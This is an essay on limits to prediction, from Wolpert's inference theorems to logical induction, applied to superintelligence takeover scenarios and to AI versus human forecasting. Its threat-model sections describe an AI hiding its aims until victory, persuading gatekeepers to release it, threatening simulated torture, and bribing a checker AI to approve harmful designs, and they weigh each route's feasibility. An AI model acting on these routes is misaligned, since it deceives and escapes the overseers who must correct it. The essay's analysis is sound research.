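If the agent always types "red" when it cannot find a consistent answer, everyone, including the agent, can work out that the green light will come on. But the agent cannot type the correct answer without making it wrong.

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor could fully predict its own future, and others soon applied similar arguments to human choice. Donald MacKay concluded that a person's choice stays logically open until they make it, even if their brain is deterministic. Michael Scriven thought that human behaviour has an essential unpredictability. Rummens and Cuypers reject both conclusions, because a mindless device can also be built to do the opposite of what it is told it will do, and an outside observer could predict both the device and the person.

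Ismael adds that the delay of light would keep any agent inside the world from having all of Laplace's data anyway. But the agent fails here because its own prediction helps to cause the result, not because it lacks data. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that an engineer could build the box so that small measurement errors didn't affect which light came on. The agent could then easily predict the box from ordinary data if someone else typed in the prediction.

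### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) turns this kind of argument into a general theorem. He considers every history of the universe that the laws of physics allow. In each history, an "inference device" has a setup and a conclusion. The setup includes the question someone asks it and any data or program they give it. The conclusion is yes or no.

Suppose the device has to find out whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy or clear at noon. It "infers" this fact if one setup guarantees a correct answer to "Is it cloudy?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "Is it clear?" In symbols, let u be a history, X(u) the setup, Y(u) the conclusion (1 for yes and −1 for no), and Γ(u) the fact. The device infers Γ if for every possible value γ there is a setup x such that, in every history with X(u) = x,

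Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ

The device cannot infer Γ when Γ is its own conclusion, Y. To correctly answer the question "Is your conclusion no?", it would have to conclude yes exactly when its conclusion is no. That requires Y = −Y, which is impossible when Y is 1 or −1.

The question can also be about the future. Suppose the device must answer at 11 o'clock whether the universe will be outside a set of states, H, at noon. H contains every state the universe could be in at noon if the device answers yes at 11. If the device answers yes, the universe will be inside H, so the answer is wrong. If it answers no, that answer is also wrong, because the universe will be outside H. Laws that are deterministic in both directions never turn two different states into the same state, so a universe in which the device answered no can't reach a state in H at noon.

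The proof does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, and it applies to a device with unlimited computing power. Wolpert points out that it holds even if someone programs the correct answer into the device beforehand. A second device might answer the questions the first cannot, but the two together form a larger device that also has a question it cannot answer.

The definition doesn't require the answer to come before the event, so the theorem also covers observation and memory, and no recording device can correctly answer every question about the past.

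### Two agents that predict each other

Wolpert's second theorem concerns two devices, Alice and Bob, that try to infer each other's conclusions. A grid can represent their possible setups, with one row for each of Bob's and one column for each of Alice's. Each square contains "same" if that pair of setups leads them to give the same answer, and "different" otherwise.

To answer "Is Alice saying yes?" reliably, Bob needs a row in which every square is marked "same", and to answer "Is Alice saying no?" he needs one in which every square is marked "different". If he has both rows, every column contains both marks, so Alice has no setup that reliably answers either question about Bob. They therefore cannot both infer each other, however large the grid is.

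The theorem requires every square of the grid to be possible, which means that the setup of one device never restricts the setup of the other. Wolpert calls such devices distinguishable. Without this condition, both can succeed. Suppose someone always asks Alice and Bob the same question about each other. When the question is whether the other is saying yes, they both say yes. When it is whether the other is saying no, Alice says yes and Bob says no. All four answers are correct.

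This condition is unnecessary for a stricter kind of inference. Bob "strongly infers" Alice if he can put her into any setup he likes and still correctly answer either question about her conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other. Strong inference is transitive, so if Bob and Alice strongly inferred each other, Bob would strongly infer himself, which the first theorem rules out.

Both theorems concern guaranteed answers, and the second becomes much weaker if occasional errors are acceptable. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) shows that two distinguishable devices can both be right almost all the time if the combinations of setups in which they can't both be right are rare enough. The limit is stronger if each device has two equally likely setups and the devices' setups are chosen independently. Two equally accurate devices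 can then each be right at most 75 per cent of the time, averaged over the two questions. They can reach this by always getting one question right and guessing the other.

### Which questions the theorems affect

The first theorem shows that every device fails on some question, but the question in the proof is about the device's own answer, which few people would need to know. Wolpert says the limits are often irrelevant because we usually care about particular facts, and he proves that for any particular fact, some possible device could infer it. That does not mean anyone could build the device. His definition of inference is also very generous, since it counts answers that are right by accident.

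In practice, it matters how strongly a prediction affects the thing being predicted. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of Jupiter's orbit, which astronomers can calculate without accounting for the gravitational pull of their computers. Ismael says that people forecasting the tides in New Zealand can also ignore their own influence, but that people forecasting elections and share prices often cannot. If a trusted forecaster announces that a share will double in price next month, people will start buying it today.

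A superintelligence might face this problem more often than we do, because the more it changes the world, the more its forecasts depend on its own future decisions. But it would also have more control over the result, and control can make up for poor prediction, as it does in pinball.

### Hidden predictions

The simplest way to predict the box is to keep the prediction secret. Aaronson points out that self-reference cannot stop Alice from predicting Bob if she seals her prediction in an envelope until he has acted. She could also publish the prediction encrypted and release the key later to prove that she had not changed it.

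Keeping the prediction secret from the box doesn't help if the box can compute it, as in Scriven's version of the argument. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) shows how to build such an experiment for any deterministic predictor that always finishes within a known time. The experiment runs a copy of the predictor on a description of the whole experiment, then outputs the opposite of the first bit the copy predicts. Because the predictor is deterministic, the original makes the same wrong prediction as the copy.

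But the experiment has to include the predictor's program and data, and enough time to run them. If the predictor takes an hour, a box with equally fast hardware that must choose a light within a minute cannot finish running a copy of it. A rival that lacks the predictor's program or some of its data may not be able to copy it either.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

Even a public prediction can be right if the forecaster allows for people's reactions to it. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay home when a poll makes her look safe, so that her share of the vote is 66 per cent minus a fifth of the share the poll predicts. If the poll predicts 60 per cent, she gets 54, but if it predicts 55, she gets 55. A forecast that comes true once people have reacted to it is called a fixed point. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such an election forecast always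 exists if voters' reactions don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. The box has no fixed point because it jumps from one light to the other.

Some situations allow more than one accurate forecast. If everyone trusts an agent, its announcement that a bank will fail may start a run that makes the bank fail, while an announcement that the bank is safe may keep it open. Either forecast would be accurate, so the agent cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. Ismael thinks decisions work similarly. Someone who decides to go for a walk does not first have to discover whether they will go, because the decision helps bring the walk about.

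Forecasting probabilities helps in some cases. In a game where Alice wins if two coins match and Bob wins if they do not, each can choose heads or tails at random. Both then know the other's exact odds, and neither can do better by knowing them. (Some proposals for trade between agents that cannot communicate depend on mutual prediction.)

The box can also be made to defeat probabilities. Suppose it turns on the green light whenever the announced chance of green is below 50 per cent, and the red light otherwise. Every announced probability is wrong for that round. An agent that alternates between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent will be right on average over many rounds, because the green light will come on half the time, but that average doesn't help anyone predict which light will come on next.

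### A model smaller than the world

The agent's memory is part of the world. If the memory holds m bits and describing everything else takes n bits, an uncompressed description of the whole world needs m + n bits, which is more than the memory can hold. The agent can store a complete description only if the world has enough regularity for that description to be compressed to m bits or fewer.

In principle, that compression could be extreme. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that under certain assumptions a computer can simulate the whole universe, including itself. The universe must follow laws that a computer can calculate, and it must be able to contain a computer whose memory can keep growing. The simulation does not have to store an endless series of computers inside computers at the start, because a program can contain instructions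 for reconstructing its own text.

Wolpert's simulation eventually falls behind the real universe, so it cannot provide a complete forecast. If it ran ahead, someone could look up what it predicted they would do and then do something else, making the prediction wrong.

A real agent has limited memory and limited time to act, so it must leave things out. To plan a delivery, it might keep track of roads, traffic and the driver's working hours, and ignore the position of every leaf beside the road. This coarse-graining can work very well, but the agent may drop a detail that later matters, such as a leaf that blocks a drain and floods the road. It also needs simplified models of its own future behaviour and of other agents about as complex as itself. For example, it can plan to compare three routes tomorrow without already knowing which one it will choose.

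### Consequences an agent has not worked out

Even a simple model has more consequences than an agent can work out. Standard formal theories of knowledge ignore this limit. In these theories, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world the agent has not ruled out. If A is true in all those worlds and A implies B, then B is true in all of them too, so the agent counts as knowing B. This property is called logical omniscience.

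If agents knew everything that follows from what they know, Wolpert points out, anyone who knew the product of two huge prime numbers would also know the primes. In his own theory, an agent must be able to answer questions about what it knows, so it can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B.

Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner is never unsure about any digit of π. A real agent would have to calculate the digit or guess. Some logical consequences take too long to calculate, and Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

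In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed logical induction, a way for an agent to assign sensible probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved. The method works like a betting market. Each statement has a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the ticket's price is the probability the agent assigns to the statement. The prices must prevent any trader using a reasonably fast strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

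Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Its prices eventually settle and obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of provable statements, the market learns to give them high prices, often long before anyone could complete the proofs. It also learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to each possible value of a remote digit of π that no fast method can predict.

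The method can also handle a statement much like the box: "Today's price for this statement is below 50 cents." If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying. If it were clearly above, they would profit by selling. Over time, the price for new statements of this kind approaches 50 cents. The program sets each day's prices by searching for an approximate fixed point, which exists because the traders' orders must change smoothly with the price.

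These guarantees apply only in the long run, and the program is far too slow for practical use. Faster methods may exist, but the theorem does not specify how soon an agent will recognise any particular consequence of what it knows. An agent could have all the facts that reveal a flaw in its plan and still not notice the flaw before it has to act.

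## Threat models that depend on near-complete knowledge

People who describe how a superintelligence could defeat humanity usually explain what the AI would do but not what it would have to know. A reader can check whether such a scenario assumes near-omniscience by listing the facts the plan requires, how precisely the AI must know them, and how far ahead, and then asking whether the AI could notice and correct mistakes along the way.

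Being able to correct mistakes often matters more than precision. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the AI gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If a single mistake ruins the plan, the plan works only 36 per cent of the time. If the AI can see that a step has failed and repeat it, it finishes the plan in about 21 steps on average, counting repeats.

### A chain of events set off by one remark

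AI Impacts describes a story people tell about the power of superintelligence. An AI locked in a box makes a remark to someone that slightly changes their tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with tiny factories killing everyone. AI Impacts has never found the story in writing and thinks few people's views depend on it, so refuting it would change few people's views.

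The AI can't do anything more after the remark, so the plan requires it to know whom its listener will meet, how that person will react, whom they will then talk to, and so on for weeks or months.

Influence weakens along such a chain, much as a report became less reliable when Laplace's witnesses passed it on. Suppose the effect has to pass through 20 people, and each responds as the AI intended nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise. The last person then does what the AI wanted 50.6 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. If each link worked 99 per cent of the time, the figure would be 83 per cent. But some links may depend on whether two people happen to pass in a corridor, and a few seconds' delay can change that.

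AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could make the predictions this plan needs. That is right for a long chain with chaotic links, but it doesn't apply to a remark that persuades the listener to send one email, because the remark has to cause only one step and the AI can see whether it worked.

### Decisive technology with few experiments

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable connection to the world would soon stop needing human infrastructure. His usual example is microscopic machines that copy themselves. The AI pays or persuades someone to help make the first machines. Those build better ones, which spread unnoticed and attack everyone at the same moment.

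By "first critical try", Yudkowsky means that people must give the AI the right goals the first time, because they would not survive a failure. He doesn't claim that the AI would build its machines without testing anything, but he does say that a million failed attempts would cost too much, so the AI would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere.

Physicists already know the basic laws that self-copying machines would obey, but the AI would also need to know how a great many particular parts behave together. The molecular simulations that are practical to run can be badly wrong about how fast molecules react. An engineer can often design a circuit board that works first time because manufacturers have measured every chip on it, but nobody has comparable measurements for the parts of a self-copying machine.

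Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a similar scenario in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A critic in *Contra Collier on IABIED* thinks the bioengineering in it might fail because the AI would lack data or its simulations would be too inaccurate. The biologists this critic consulted doubted it could work without many rounds of experiments, which would take a long time to set up.

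Yudkowsky recalls that earlier critics doubted whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later did this for most proteins on ordinary hardware. This is good reason to distrust claims that a calculation is too hard. It answers the point about data less well, because AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. A designer could reduce the need for data by choosing parts whose behaviour is easy to predict, but would still have to know which parts those are.

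On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that waiting for experimental results would slow an AI down. They compare the delay to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip only to 72 minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. But they expect an AI to reduce the waiting too. It could find some answers in old data, run many quick tests at once, put several questions into one test, or build faster equipment.

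A superintelligence could also design a machine that works whichever theory is true. Engineers did this with an early GPS satellite by letting its clock run with or without the correction from Einstein's theory. The method suits a design with one or two unknowns. Thirty independent yes-or-no unknowns have about a billion combinations, and no single design is likely to cover them all unless each unknown affects only a separate part of the machine.

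How long the work takes depends mainly on how many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Suppose a project needs 1,000 experiments that take a week each. If every experiment depends on the one before, the project takes 19 years, however fast the AI thinks. If the AI can run them in ten rounds of 100, the project takes ten weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years and finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods and equipment.

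Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for self-copying machines. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become and very little about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It suggests defining one technology exactly, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long developing it would take. This doesn't require a theory of superintelligence, because if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could do the job in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

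Epoch AI found only one public estimate of this kind, by Damon Binder, who calculated that an economy with plenty of robot workers could double its solar power within weeks. It also cites older successes of the general approach, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space and gunpowder could not, made 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes and that the failures might look much worse.

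If the AI cannot run experiments and existing records lack a fact it needs, the technology will work only by luck. With laboratories and willing helpers, the AI could find the missing facts, but other people might notice the deliveries, staff and failed prototypes.

Yudkowsky expects a hostile AI to hide its aims until it is nearly certain to win. It could check how far its machines had spread before it acted, so it would not have to predict everything from the start. But it would also need to know that nobody had noticed and secretly prepared a response. If someone had, and had left no trace the AI could reach, the AI could not find out by reasoning better.

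Yudkowsky and Soares end their scenario with a chapter in which the AI's technology comes close to the limits of physics. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call these technologies speculative and say that their exact level doesn't matter. That is reasonable for a chapter meant to show how much is at stake. But Understanding AI's review of their book, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, treats AI gaining power over the physical world as a separate step in the argument. If microscopic machines turn out to need decades of experiments, that step has to depend on something else, such as robots and factories that people build for the AI.

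### Persuading a particular person

An AI could try to manipulate someone by simulating them, testing many messages on the simulation, and sending the one that worked best. AI Impacts points out that this is impossible if nobody can emulate a brain. The AI would need the present state of that person's brain, which their emails and videos do not contain, and the simulation would have to stay accurate throughout the conversation.

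People can persuade each other without near-complete knowledge of each other's minds. The Spectator describes a 2002 experiment by Yudkowsky in which a person played the part of a boxed AI over text chat. The player had two hours to persuade a gatekeeper to open the box and could offer nothing of value in return. The gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous, and at least two of them let it out. Two successes in a game are weak evidence of how often a real guard would give in, but the player didn't need a copy of anyone's brain. A persuader can adjust to each reply during the conversation.

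The AI may not need a particular person either. If an organisation has 200 employees and each has a 2 per cent chance of agreeing to a harmful request, the chance that at least one agrees is 98 per cent. However, failed attempts can expose the AI. Suppose it approaches people one at a time, and each also has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the request. If the list of people is long enough, the chance that someone reports the AI before anyone agrees is about five in seven. Better knowledge of people in general would improve the AI's odds, and it could get that knowledge from earlier conversations.

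Yudkowsky argues that people understand their own minds so poorly that a superintelligence could exploit weaknesses nobody has discovered, just as a 13th-century engineer who saw the plans of an air conditioner would not know why the air came out cold. Optical illusions and hypnosis suggest that the brain has surprising weaknesses. But the AI would have to discover any weakness that nobody has recorded, perhaps by experimenting on people. AI Impacts suggests looking at the most effective brainwashing that humans have achieved to see how far manipulation might go, though it has not done this.

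Controlling someone for years is harder than getting them to make one decision. A reader commenting on the essay by Heninger and Johnson suggests that if an AI has to keep intervening to control a person, time in the countryside away from it might be enough to clear their mind. But this would help little if the person had already let the AI out of confinement.

### Threats to simulate someone

In another scenario, the AI threatens to run many simulated copies of a person in exactly their present situation and torture the copies unless the person obeys. If there are a thousand copies and one original, and none of them can tell which they are, then by simple counting each has a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of being a copy. A selfish person might therefore obey. AI Impacts objects that the threat works only if the AI can make copies good enough that the person cannot tell whether they are one.

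This requires much less than an accurate copy. A simulated person with an invented childhood would remember it as if it had happened, and would have no original to compare it with. The AI would have to be able to run believable minds, but it would not have to know the real person's memories or predict their behaviour, even briefly. Nobody knows whether simulated minds would feel anything.

The threat has weaknesses unrelated to chaos or lost information. The person sees only a message, and an AI that can't simulate anyone could send the same one. If the person refuses, following through uses computing power and gains the AI nothing except perhaps a reputation for carrying out its threats. People who firmly refuse all such threats also give an AI less reason to make them.

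### Trade between agents that predict each other

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, where each does something for the other because it predicts that the other will do the same. Suppose each can do a favour that costs it c and is worth b to the other, and each does the favour only if it predicts that the other will. If the predictions are right with probability p, an agent that does the favour expects to gain pb − c, and one that does not expects (1 − p)b. Cooperation therefore pays if

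(2p − 1)b > c

The more the favour is worth relative to what the giver loses, the less accurate the predictions need to be. If it is worth three times as much, predictions need to be right just over two-thirds of the time. If it is worth only 10 per cent more, they must be right more than 95 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what the other has predicted. Many philosophers reject this, because the choice cannot change a prediction that a distant agent has already made.

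The agents also have to know something about each other. If no signal has ever passed between them, each can only guess what kinds of agents exist, what they want and how they decide. AI Impacts argues that chaos rules out trades that depend on unpredictable behaviour, but leaves room for general norms that many agents might follow without detailed models of one another. The chaos objection applies better to brains than to computer programs. Digital hardware corrects small errors, so a program that receives the same input normally gives the same output.

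Yudkowsky is more concerned about AIs that are in contact and can examine each other's code. Suppose people use one AI to check another's designs for danger. The designer could promise the checker half of whatever it gains if the checker approves a harmful design. The checker would have to verify that the designer will keep its promise. No method can work out what every program will do, but a designer that wants the checker's trust can write a program that is easy to check. Wolpert's limit on mutual prediction is not much of an obstacle either, since both agents want to be predictable. It may be harder for the checker to confirm that the designer is running the code it showed the checker.

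Humans could not follow this reasoning well enough to join in. Yudkowsky therefore expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. The prediction depends on how well AIs can verify each other's promises, which they could do without knowing much about the rest of the world.

### Plans that need only an advantage

An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as its opponents has nearly two years of thinking time for each week of theirs. It can use that time to react to events instead of forecasting them all in advance. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay imagines an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually clever and careful humans, each running at 100 times normal speed, with trillions of robot bodies around the world. This AI still could not predict the weather a month ahead, but its robots could go and check whatever it did not know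 and redo work that had failed.

Hacking suits an AI with limited foresight especially well. An attacker can often get a copy of the program its target uses and practise on it privately. The copy is exact because the program is digital, so a flaw in one copy is usually present in all the others. Practising on an exact copy of a person would require a brain emulation.

In 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to VUB, a university in Brussels. Anthropic used the model for defence, but an attacker with the same list could have done serious damage without forecasting anything weeks ahead. The attacker would only have needed to know which systems still had the flaws, and could have moved on to another target whenever an attack failed.

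People might also give AI power gradually, without the AI planning it. A reader of Understanding AI suggests that the economy could come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do enormous harm, before anyone discovered that the AI was dangerous. Each step would look sensible at the time because the AI was doing useful work. The AI would not need to predict where the process would end.

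Another reader replied that people use many competing AI models and can replace one that behaves badly. That protects them if the models fail in different ways and some help catch the others, but much less if all the models share a fault or can make the kind of deal Yudkowsky describes.

The table applies the test to each scenario.

| Scenario | What the AI must know | How far ahead | Can it correct mistakes? | Effect of the limits |
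| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One remark and a long chain of events | what many particular people will do | weeks or months | no | defeat it |
| New technology without tests | how every important part behaves | until the machine has done its job | no | defeat it if existing data lack a necessary fact |
| New technology with tests | the same, but it can find out | one experiment at a time | yes | slow it |
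| Persuasion using an exact copy of a brain | the brain's present state | a conversation | partly | defeat exact prediction |
| Ordinary persuasion | how people tend to react | one reply | yes | leave it mostly untouched |
| Threat to simulate someone | how to make a believable person | hardly at all | not needed | leave it mostly untouched |
| Trade without any contact | what distant agents want and how they decide | as long as the deal lasts | no | restrict it to general norms |
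| Deals between AIs in contact | each other's code | as long as the deal lasts | yes | leave them mostly untouched |
| Speed and many copies | what is happening now | until the next action | yes | leave them untouched |
| Hacking | a flaw and who has it | seconds to days | yes | leave it untouched |
| Gradual transfer of power | how to do useful work | one task | yes | leave it untouched |

### Beating humans, not physics

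The most common reply to arguments from physical limits is that an AI only has to outperform people, who face the same limits. One reader of Understanding AI wrote that such an AI "just needs to be a lot better than us". *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that humans will probably keep making progress, so there must be useful regularities left to find, and an AI might find them first.

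The reply works for contests between an AI and people, but not when the obstacle is nature. A machine with a faulty part will fail however badly the AI's opponents reason. An AI that relies on new technology therefore has to meet whatever standard that technology requires, though it might need only slightly better technology than its opponents have.

A limit that applies to both sides of a contest can reduce the advantage of the cleverer one. AI Impacts discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters more for short-term goals than for long-term ones, where detailed predictions fail and people rely on rules of thumb. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. On this view, a human chief executive with AI advisers might do about as well in the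 long run as a superintelligence.

AI Impacts doubts this, because finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and the Swedish data may only show that leaders need other skills, such as charisma. Even where chaos keeps the gains from extra intelligence small, they can add up. An AI that wins 55 per cent of independent contests has an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 contests, and a more than 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 1,001.

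This assumes that the AI survives its defeats. If people would discover its aims and shut it down after one loss, it has to win every time, and its chance of winning ten contests in a row is about one in 400. An AI that must stay hidden therefore needs much more reliable knowledge than one that can compete openly, as a company does.

Defenders can sometimes use these limits. Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay points out that people can make themselves unpredictable by basing decisions on random numbers that an opponent cannot influence. If inspectors choose one parcel in ten at random, a smuggler has a 35 per cent chance of getting ten parcels past them. A superintelligence can't improve those odds by reasoning about which parcels they will open. It would have to bribe an inspector, steal the random numbers or hide the goods better.

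### When one route is blocked

A plan's defenders can also reply that an AI would have many routes to the same goal, so ruling out one proves little. If ten routes each have an independent 20 per cent chance of success, an AI that can try them all has an 89 per cent chance that at least one works. But if all ten depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether a certain kind of molecular machine is possible, ten attempts may be hardly better than one. And if the first failure alerts people, the AI may never get to try the second route.

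A hostile AI would also tend to avoid plans that these limits defeat and use ones that need less knowledge. AI Impacts expects any intelligent planner to prefer plans that involve less chaos, because they are easier to make. In the discussion of Heninger's pinball essay, Gwern gives the example of reducing hurricane damage by changing tax and insurance rules decades ahead, so that fewer people build holiday homes on the coast. This doesn't require predicting any individual storm.

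An argument that physical limits on knowledge make superintelligence safe would have to cover every workable route to harm, and the arguments about chaos and lost data fall far short of that. But a long list of routes is not evidence that any particular one works. Someone whose argument relies on an unnamed technology still has to explain how the AI could develop it with the data and tests available. Hacking and the gradual transfer of power need no such explanation, but they would give people more chances to notice and respond than a sudden attack by invisible machines would.

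## Capability forecasts and the practical effect of the limits

Anyone who forecasts what AI will achieve has to make assumptions about which facts it will lack. These assumptions vary widely, and events since 2024 have begun to test some of them.

### What the forecasts assume

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He asks how much extra intelligence would help with each task, since progress may also be limited by a lack of data or by the time cells take to grow and patients take to recover. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too little data to choose between them, so superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Amodei also accepts that even a very powerful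 AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than we can.

He still expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. This requires an AI that runs experiments and invents instruments, because analysing existing data would not be enough. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Part of his evidence is that scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool. But some of that delay may have come from a lack of other knowledge and equipment, which talent alone would not have supplied. A reader commenting on a copy of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, makes the opposite objection, that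 nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks cannot be sped up or avoided.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much less from extra intelligence in some areas. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that chess is a misleading example because few real tasks reward fast calculation so heavily. They think much of the error in political forecasts comes from chance and cannot be removed, and that trained people are already close to the minimum error. They therefore predict that AI will not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

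*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) depends on the broader premise that intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to plan.

In response to this kind of argument, Sotala (2016) argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that a limit can exist without humans being anywhere near it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had concluded that long-term political forecasting was impossible. They asked how anyone could have foreseen the 20th century if the eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had produced girls instead. Yet Sotala points out that the best amateurs in a later forecasting contest, known as superforecasters, beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than other contestants were 100 days ahead. Skill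 can therefore make a large difference to forecasts nearly a year ahead, though this doesn't show that it would over decades.

Sotala also thinks an AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks, which would require it to acquire its skills quickly. Sotala's review of human expertise suggests this would be hardest where feedback is scarce. Weather forecasters become good because they soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts often never find out. An AI would face the same shortage of feedback unless old records could supply it.

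*AI 2027*, which forecast faster progress, predicted that AI would be able to replace humans at most economically useful tasks within about two years, according to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. Forecasts of this kind rely on AI speeding up AI research. They depend less than Amodei's does on AI gaining knowledge of the outside world, because most AI research experiments run on computers and give results within hours or days.

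### AI against professional forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, which are AI models with software that searches for news and combines several estimates. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether a company will file to sell shares by a certain date. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the humans did.

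| Tournament | Bots' score against humans | Clear win for humans? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap between the humans and the bots is far too small to show that the humans were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus found that the humans did better on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions in the spring, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

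ForecastBench, a separate test, uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026.

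The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute used statistics to estimate how the same people would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with people who had stopped taking part two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The Metaculus tournaments don't have this problem, because both teams forecast the same events at the same time.

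Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not pull clearly ahead of humans at forecasting, and so far it has not. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. It is premature to call the forecasting prediction false, though bots have closed a large gap in about a year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) calls the prediction a great test case and expects a decisive answer within two years. It also describes a man whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. This shows that the AI could beat other traders, but it could have done so by checking hundreds of markets a week, without being more accurate than the best humans on any one question.

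Speed can also improve accuracy. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take a skilled forecaster a week. One bot read official Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a question. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete with the best humans. De Neufville now thinks human forecasters often use judgement because they lack time for proper analysis.

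Even if the scores level off, they won't show how much of the remaining error is irreducible. If the likelier answer to every question had a true probability of 91 per cent, a perfect forecaster would score about 0.08, almost the same as the superforecasters, but nobody knows the true probabilities. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) offers a hint. It compared 527 human and AI forecasters with betting market prices on ForecastBench questions, and none clearly beat the market after allowing for luck. Perhaps the prices already reflected nearly all the public information, or perhaps there were too few questions to detect a small improvement. Private information could still allow better forecasts.

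### Predicting how people's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, tested whether detailed data about people make their lives predictable. The 160 teams had nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best models explained about 20 per cent of the differences between families in school grades and material hardship, and only about 5 per cent for the other outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best models. Explaining 20 per cent of the variation reduces the typical error by only 11 per cent.

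To find out why, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and published the results in 2024. Some important facts were missing from the survey, and some important events happened after the data ended. The survey also covered few families relative to its number of variables, which made it hard to learn which variables mattered. A superintelligence could partly make up for the small sample with general knowledge about families. But it could not learn from data ending at age nine that a child would fall ill at twelve, unless the data already contained some sign of the illness.

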